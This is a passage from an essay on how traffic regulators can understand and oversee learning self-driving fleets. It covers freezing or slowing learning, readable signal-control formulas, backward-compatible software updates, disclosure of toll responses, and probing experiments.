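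Being able to understand the cars matters more when a regulator plans something new, because a forecast based on habit may fail once the toll changes. How well officials can understand the cars also depends on the conditions in which they observe them. If officials think the cars are equally likely to value a minute saved at 10 or 30 cents, a thousand trips over a bridge that saves 25 minutes won't change those odds, because cars with either value would take the bridge. On a day when the bridge saves only 15 minutes, the two values lead to different routes. If the cars follow their rule nine times out of ten, a single trip that day moves the odds from even to 9 to 1.

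A fleet could send a few cars on trips chosen to reveal its priorities, much as a robot can exaggerate a movement to show its goal. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested how much exaggeration helps. Novice observers found the robot's intention easier to read when its movements were exaggerated within a set limit on how surprising they could be. Beyond that limit, the movements confused them and lowered their confidence. Revealing trips would also take up passengers' time, and no published experiment appears to have tested them with route choice.

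### Slowing or pausing the learning

Shen and colleagues advise designers to consider limiting the complexity of the algorithms in independent robots, or at least making them more transparent to regulators. Their experiments compared cars that learned with cars that did not learn at all, so they support only the most extreme form of this advice, which is to remove learning entirely. Instead of removing it, an owner could slow the learning, pause it between releases, or introduce each release gradually.

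A cap on learning speed could make daily traffic easier to forecast, because slower learning makes tomorrow's traffic more like today's. In the two-road model, slower learning also raises the demand at which the equilibrium becomes unstable. But a cap could make a policy harder to judge, because the regulator would have to wait longer to see what a toll does. If the travel time on a road changes permanently, a car with a learning rate of 0.5 corrects at least 90 per cent of its error in four drives. At a learning rate of 0.1, this takes 22 drives, or about a month of weekday commuting. The toll game's cars had learning rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With rates spread between 0 and 0.1 instead, the average car would still have had 65 per cent of its error after nine drives, compared with 10 per cent in the actual game.

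Pausing learning between releases avoids this drift. Aviation authorities already distinguish between systems that stay fixed after training and those that continue to change in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls the first kind "learned" and the second "learning". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance from the same year covers systems trained in advance but not those that learn in operation. An inspector can test the version of a learned system that will be in use, although it may still be as hard to understand as any other neural network.

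The harm from a pause in learning depends on what the owner freezes. In the earlier example of roadworks on Pigou's narrow road, cars with frozen travel-time estimates would take 7.5 minutes longer on average than cars that kept learning. Over 90 daily trips, the average traveller would lose more than 11 hours.

An owner can avoid most of this loss by freezing only the rule and letting the cars read current travel times. The cars then respond to roadworks at once but weigh time against tolls in the same way until the next release. A regulator would still need to know which traffic data the rule uses. Traffic can also overshoot without any learning if every car reacts to the same data at the same moment.

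Freezing also has the drawback of concentrating months of change into one day. An owner could make the change less abrupt by giving each new version to part of the fleet first. An authority that can tell the versions apart could then compare them in the same traffic. Suppose 100 cars in a fleet of 1,000 have the new version and about half the cars normally use a certain road. If the cars choose independently, the margin of error in comparing how often the two versions use that road would be about 10 percentage points after one day and about 2 after 20 days.

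But a small trial can miss what happens when the whole fleet changes. In the experiments of Psarou and colleagues, every learning method worked when one car used it, but most failed when ten did. Staged releases would also delay urgent repairs, so safety repairs would need an exemption. Waymo's school-bus fix reached every affected car in 12 days, and a slower schedule would have left more faulty cars near children. No published trial has tested any of these limits with people regulating traffic.

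### Using rules that people can read

A frozen neural network can contain many thousands of numbers that mean nothing to an engineer. Researchers who work on traffic signals have tried replacing such networks with short formulas. Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2019), in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, designed a controller that works as follows:

1. For each movement through the junction, such as eastbound cars turning left, sensors supply six measurements: the number of stopped cars, the number approaching, the total and average time the stopped cars have waited, the average queue per lane, and the average speed of approaching cars.
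2. For each pair of movements that can safely go together, the controller multiplies every measurement by a weight, raises the result to a power and adds everything up.
3. It multiplies this sum by a factor that depends on how the junction must clear before that pair can go.
4. The pair with the highest score gets the green light for at least three seconds, and the process repeats.

The learning consists of adjusting the weights and powers. The researchers call a scoring rule "regulatable" if increasing any one measurement, with the others held constant, can only push the score in one direction. An engineer can then trace a change of lights to particular measurements, and can adjust a measurement's weight without causing it to have the opposite effect in heavy traffic.

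The paper illustrates the idea with a simpler version that has four measurements and no powers. The table shows how much each measurement contributes when cars are waiting to turn left from the eastbound road.

| Movement | Queue | Approaching cars | Waiting time | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, straight on | 0.00 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 2.43 |
| Westbound, left turn | 3.64 | 0.77 | 4.65 | 11.04 | 20.10 |
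| Eastbound, straight on | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 1.98 |
| Eastbound, left turn | 5.32 | 1.67 | 10.34 | 0.00 | 17.33 |

Westbound traffic keeps its green light because it scores higher, 22.53 to 19.31. Almost half of the westbound score comes from the speed of cars approaching the left turn. An engineer who knows that the eastbound turning lane is too short for its queue could switch the lights in this situation by increasing the weight on that queue by about 61 per cent.

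The full rule is less transparent. The junction in the main experiment, in Murray, Utah, has 11 pairs of movements, so the rule has 352 weights and powers. The definition also allows a score that always falls as a queue grows, so someone has to check that each measurement changes the score in the right direction. The six measurements overlap. When another car joins the queue, the number of stopped cars rises, but the average waiting time falls because the new car has only just stopped. If the rule gives enough weight to average waiting time, an extra car can lower the priority of its own queue.

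Ault and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation based on three days of real traffic counts, the busiest with more than 61,000 vehicles in 14 hours. They compared it with an actuated controller, a common type that uses sensors to adjust the length of each green light. When a search program tuned the weights in advance, the rule cut delays by up to 30 per cent compared with the actuated controller and was competitive with a neural network. No city could run the search on a live junction, because it took about 4,000 simulated days, or 11 years, to settle and tried some terrible settings in the process.

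For live use, the researchers let a neural network learn in the background and trained the readable rule to copy its choices. The best version cut delays by up to 19.4 per cent compared with the actuated controller. It beat that controller after one day of training in low and medium traffic, but needed 20 days in heavy traffic. The neural network performed even better when it controlled the lights itself. Making the rule readable therefore reduced performance only slightly when the rule had years of simulated training, and somewhat more when it had to learn during live use. The comparison with the actuated controller may overstate the benefits of both methods, because that controller followed a fixed order and could hold a green light for up to 300 seconds. Better settings might have narrowed the gap.

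Later work aims for much shorter rules. *SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) describes a program that builds formulas from eight traffic measurements and basic operations such as addition and multiplication. It tests each formula in simulation and favours those that give the shortest average travel time. One illustrative formula squares the share of vehicles waiting to enter the junction on a given movement, then subtracts the share waiting in the lane they want to enter.

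Suppose 20 vehicles are at a junction. Ten are waiting to go north, where two others are stuck in the exit lane, and six are waiting to go east, where the exit is clear. North scores 0.5² − 0.1 = 0.15 and east scores 0.3² = 0.09, so north goes first. If the two remaining vehicles also get stuck in the northern exit, north's score falls to 0.05 and east goes first. A resident who complained about the lights could follow this calculation.

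Liao and colleagues report better performance than a range of other methods on real traffic data, which suggests that a short formula can perform well. In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from trained neural networks and search for compact programs that imitate them. These programs transferred better to new situations and needed far less computing, but they were competitive only for "most" families of neural controller.

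All these results come from simulation, and there is stronger evidence that the rules move traffic than that people understand them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that Ault and colleagues assumed that a regulatable rule is interpretable. Researchers could test this by asking engineers to predict which light comes next, or what a new weight would do, and comparing their answers with those of engineers who watch a neural network instead.

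The adaptive cars in the toll game already met the definition of regulatable, because their estimated utility for a destination always fell when a toll or an estimated travel time rose. Participants still achieved no measurable improvement with them. Participants had not seen the rule, however, and the travel-time estimates it used were hidden and changing. A readable formula may help a regulator only if the regulator can also see its inputs.

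Restricting the commands a program can issue is a weaker measure than restricting the rule it uses to choose them. *Self-Regulating Cars*, by Bhardwaj, Asim and colleagues, describes a central program that sets a maximum speed for each stretch of motorway, typically two to three kilometres long. The program chooses from a fixed list of speeds, which the researchers consider easier to interpret and suitable for display to human drivers. In a simulation of roads around Mainz in Germany, it raised throughput by 5 per cent and cut average delay by 13 per cent, compared with no control.

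A driver can easily understand an instruction to stay below 80 km/h, but a neural network chooses the speeds, so a supervisor cannot tell from the list of permitted speeds why a stretch has that limit. With five permitted speeds and ten stretches, the program could choose among nearly 10 million combinations. The gains are measured against uncontrolled traffic, so they do not show how much efficiency is lost by restricting the program to a fixed list. The cars in this system also obey a central controller, unlike the independent fleets that a toll authority faces.

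### Keeping new versions compatible with old ones

A better version of the software can still leave an overseer worse off if it fails where the overseer doesn't expect it to. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) and the related paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) propose measuring this with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

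Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases. The new one corrects 15 of the 20 old errors but makes 10 new ones, so it is right in 85. It is still right in 70 of the 80 cases the old version got right, which gives it a compatibility score of 87.5 per cent. A user who had learned when to trust the old version would be wrong to trust the new one in the other ten.

The researchers tested the effect of such errors on online workers, who played a game in which an AI assistant labelled objects as defective or not. A worker could accept the label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose a safe option that paid nothing. The assistant was right 80 per cent of the time, so always accepting its labels earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects it mislabelled, such as blue squares.

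Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85 per cent. Workers performed better after the update if it introduced no new errors. If it did, they performed worse than they would have with the less accurate version, because they had to learn the assistant's weaknesses again.

Accepting a single wrong label cost a worker 16 cents. Even a worker who knew exactly when the assistant was wrong would gain an average of only 15 cents from the update over the remaining 75 rounds, because average earnings would rise from 3.2 to 3.4 cents a round. The experiment shows that improving a system can make a team perform worse, but how often this happens elsewhere depends on how much harm misplaced trust does.

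Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained programs on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000 and averaged the results over 500 runs. The retrained programs all scored higher on a standard measure of accuracy, but they got many cases wrong that the earlier versions had got right.

| What the program predicted | Compatibility, logistic regression | Compatibility, neural network |
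|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict would reoffend | 72% | 53% |
| Whether a borrower would fail to repay | 66% | 63% |
| Whether a hospital patient would die | 40% | 76% |

One way to keep an updated model compatible with its old version is to add a penalty during training for errors in cases that the old version got right. Developers choose the size of the penalty. Compatibility improved at first with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to individual users, and the benefits varied widely among them.

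For a fleet, an engineer could apply the original score to safety rules, where the right answer is clear. Waymo's older software handled certain stops for school buses correctly and the August 2025 release did not, which is the kind of error the score counts. But the test cases would have to include enough school buses. If the fault affected one case in a thousand, the overall score could still be 99.9 per cent, so developers would need separate scores for rare but serious situations.

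Route choice has no correct answer of this kind. An owner could instead run the old and new versions on the same thousand trips under a range of tolls and report how often they choose the same route. A toll authority would want to know about every change, including those that improve the journey, because each one can make the authority's model out of date. Bansal and colleagues also considered a penalty for any departure from the old version, and noted that it would encourage the new version to copy old mistakes. Copying them has some value for a regulator who has learned to allow for those mistakes, but it would mean longer trips for passengers.

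Regulating a fleet also differs from playing the game, in which workers took advice from one assistant and saw after each round whether it was right. A toll authority influences thousands of cars and may wait weeks for a result. The experiment makes compatibility promising for traffic, but no published study appears to have tested it with vehicle regulators.

### Telling the regulator what learns

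An owner could tell the authority whether its cars learn. The toll game suggests this would be useful, because participants with adaptive cars did about as well as chance at judging whether the cars learned. The owner would have to specify what changes and when, because "Our cars use machine learning" could describe either a network frozen in January or one that changes after every trip.

The data the cars learn from also matters. A car that learns only from its own trips can keep an outdated estimate for a road it avoids. If the fleet shares travel times, all its cars may learn of a clear road on the same morning. An authority would also want to know whether the software uses past tolls to predict future ones, because if it does, a temporary toll can affect behaviour long after it ends.

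The most useful disclosure might be a record of how the cars respond to simulated tolls. For example, a fleet owner might report that a 50-cent rise diverts 20 per cent of its cars on the first day but only 12 per cent after four weeks, once cars have learned that the tolled road is faster. The later figure matters because two fleets with the same first-day response might differ greatly after a month. The authority could use these figures without seeing the code and check them against real traffic.

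Such figures have three problems. Owners may regard them as trade secrets, though an authority could reduce this problem by keeping them confidential. An owner who wants low tolls could also tune the software to overreact in the standard tests. An authority could make this harder by choosing some of the test conditions itself after the owner has submitted the software. Finally, a simulation of one fleet depends on assumptions about the others, so its results may be wrong once a competitor changes its software.

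The closest evidence comes from other tasks. A language-model program played rock, paper, scissors much better once researchers described its opponents' strategies to it, but people who received an explanation of a biased dot-counting algorithm did not make more accurate guesses. A figure for the effect of a toll may be easier to act on than a description of an algorithm, because the regulator wants to know what the toll will do. An experiment could test this by giving some players of the toll game a response table, others a description of the learning rule, and the rest neither.

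### Probing, waiting and measuring

Without cooperation from the owners, an authority has to learn from its own interventions. It could use a routine like this one:

1. Write down how many cars each road is expected to carry after the change, both at first and after several weeks.
2. Change one toll and leave the others alone.
3. Measure the first response, then wait and measure again.
4. Restore the old toll and check whether the old traffic pattern returns.
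5. Compare the results with the forecast and correct the regulator's model.

An authority that writes down its forecasts in advance can keep a record of its errors. If the errors suddenly grow while the roads and tolls stay the same, a fleet may have changed its software. Returning a changed toll to its previous level helps the authority distinguish a direct response to the price from a lasting effect of learning, such as cars still avoiding a road where they were once stuck.

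The waiting period has some experimental support. Operators of robot swarms can sometimes get better results by waiting before they intervene, an effect called neglect benevolence. In the toll game, participants did better with simple cars when a budget limited their changes, but the budget made no significant difference with adaptive cars. Nobody has tested the full routine.

Its main weakness is the time it needs. Suppose a road carries 200 fleet cars in the rush hour, and the number varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent level, the authority needs roughly

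2 × 2.8² × (20 / effect)²

days at each toll, where "effect" is the number of cars the toll diverts. If a small rise diverts 10 cars, this comes to about 63 days at the old toll and 63 at the new one. With weekday measurements only, the trial lasts almost six months, twice as long as Waymo's faulty release was in use. A rise that diverts 20 cars needs only about 16 days at each toll. Larger probes give quicker answers, but drivers have to pay for them, and a bad guess does more harm.

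The calculation also assumes that each day is independent, which is unlikely if the cars learn from previous days. Switching the toll every other day would spread both tolls across the same season, but learning cars would never have time to adjust to either toll. The authority could instead change the toll on some roads and compare them with similar roads elsewhere, as long as diverted traffic does not end up on the comparison roads.

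Software could help the regulator choose which probes are worth running. Shen and colleagues recommend tools that help regulators to model the robots' behaviour, or to divide their time between studying the robots and intervening. A tool that compares possible tolls would help more with this than the traffic warnings they tested. In the bridge example, it could simulate each toll under both possible values of time. The authority could learn which value is right by raising the extra cost from $2 to $3, but not by raising it to $2.40, because the cars would then stay on the bridge under either value.

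Such a tool can mislead if its list of possible rules omits the one the software follows. Suppose the software values a minute at 10 cents on weekdays and 30 cents at weekends, but the list has no rule that varies by day. A trial on a Tuesday would then produce a confident but wrong forecast for Saturday. The display should therefore show a range of outcomes and flag cases that none of its candidate rules can explain. A researcher could test it against the original screen in the toll game, asking participants for a forecast before every change.

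### What limiting learning costs

Adaptive cars outperformed simple ones when nobody regulated the traffic, so a rule against learning could make journeys slower. Simple cars did best only under a regulator with limited power, so removing learning relies on someone setting the tolls well.

Simple cars are the better choice only if good tolls are likely enough, and the threshold depends on differences in throughput that Shen and colleagues did not report. For illustration, suppose simple cars reach 90 per cent of the best possible throughput with good tolls and 40 per cent without, while adaptive cars reach 70 per cent either way. Simple cars then do better on average only if the tolls are good more than (70 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 60 per cent, of the time. A city that has few staff or cannot legally change its tolls might do better with adaptive cars.

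The water game strengthens the objection. Adaptive devices did best when nobody changed the prices, and simple devices under a limited regulator had no significant advantage over them. Banning learning in the game would have made the building depend on a skilled regulator without any clear gain.

The objection is much weaker against a fleet that freezes its rule but continues to read current traffic. The simple cars in the toll game were slow without a regulator because they had no information about congestion, which a fleet with a frozen rule can still use. Such a fleet would lose only what its software could have learned between releases. If the owner also tested each new version on a common set of trial tolls before releasing it, an authority could update its model on the day the cars changed and reserve its slower road experiments for checking the owner's figures.
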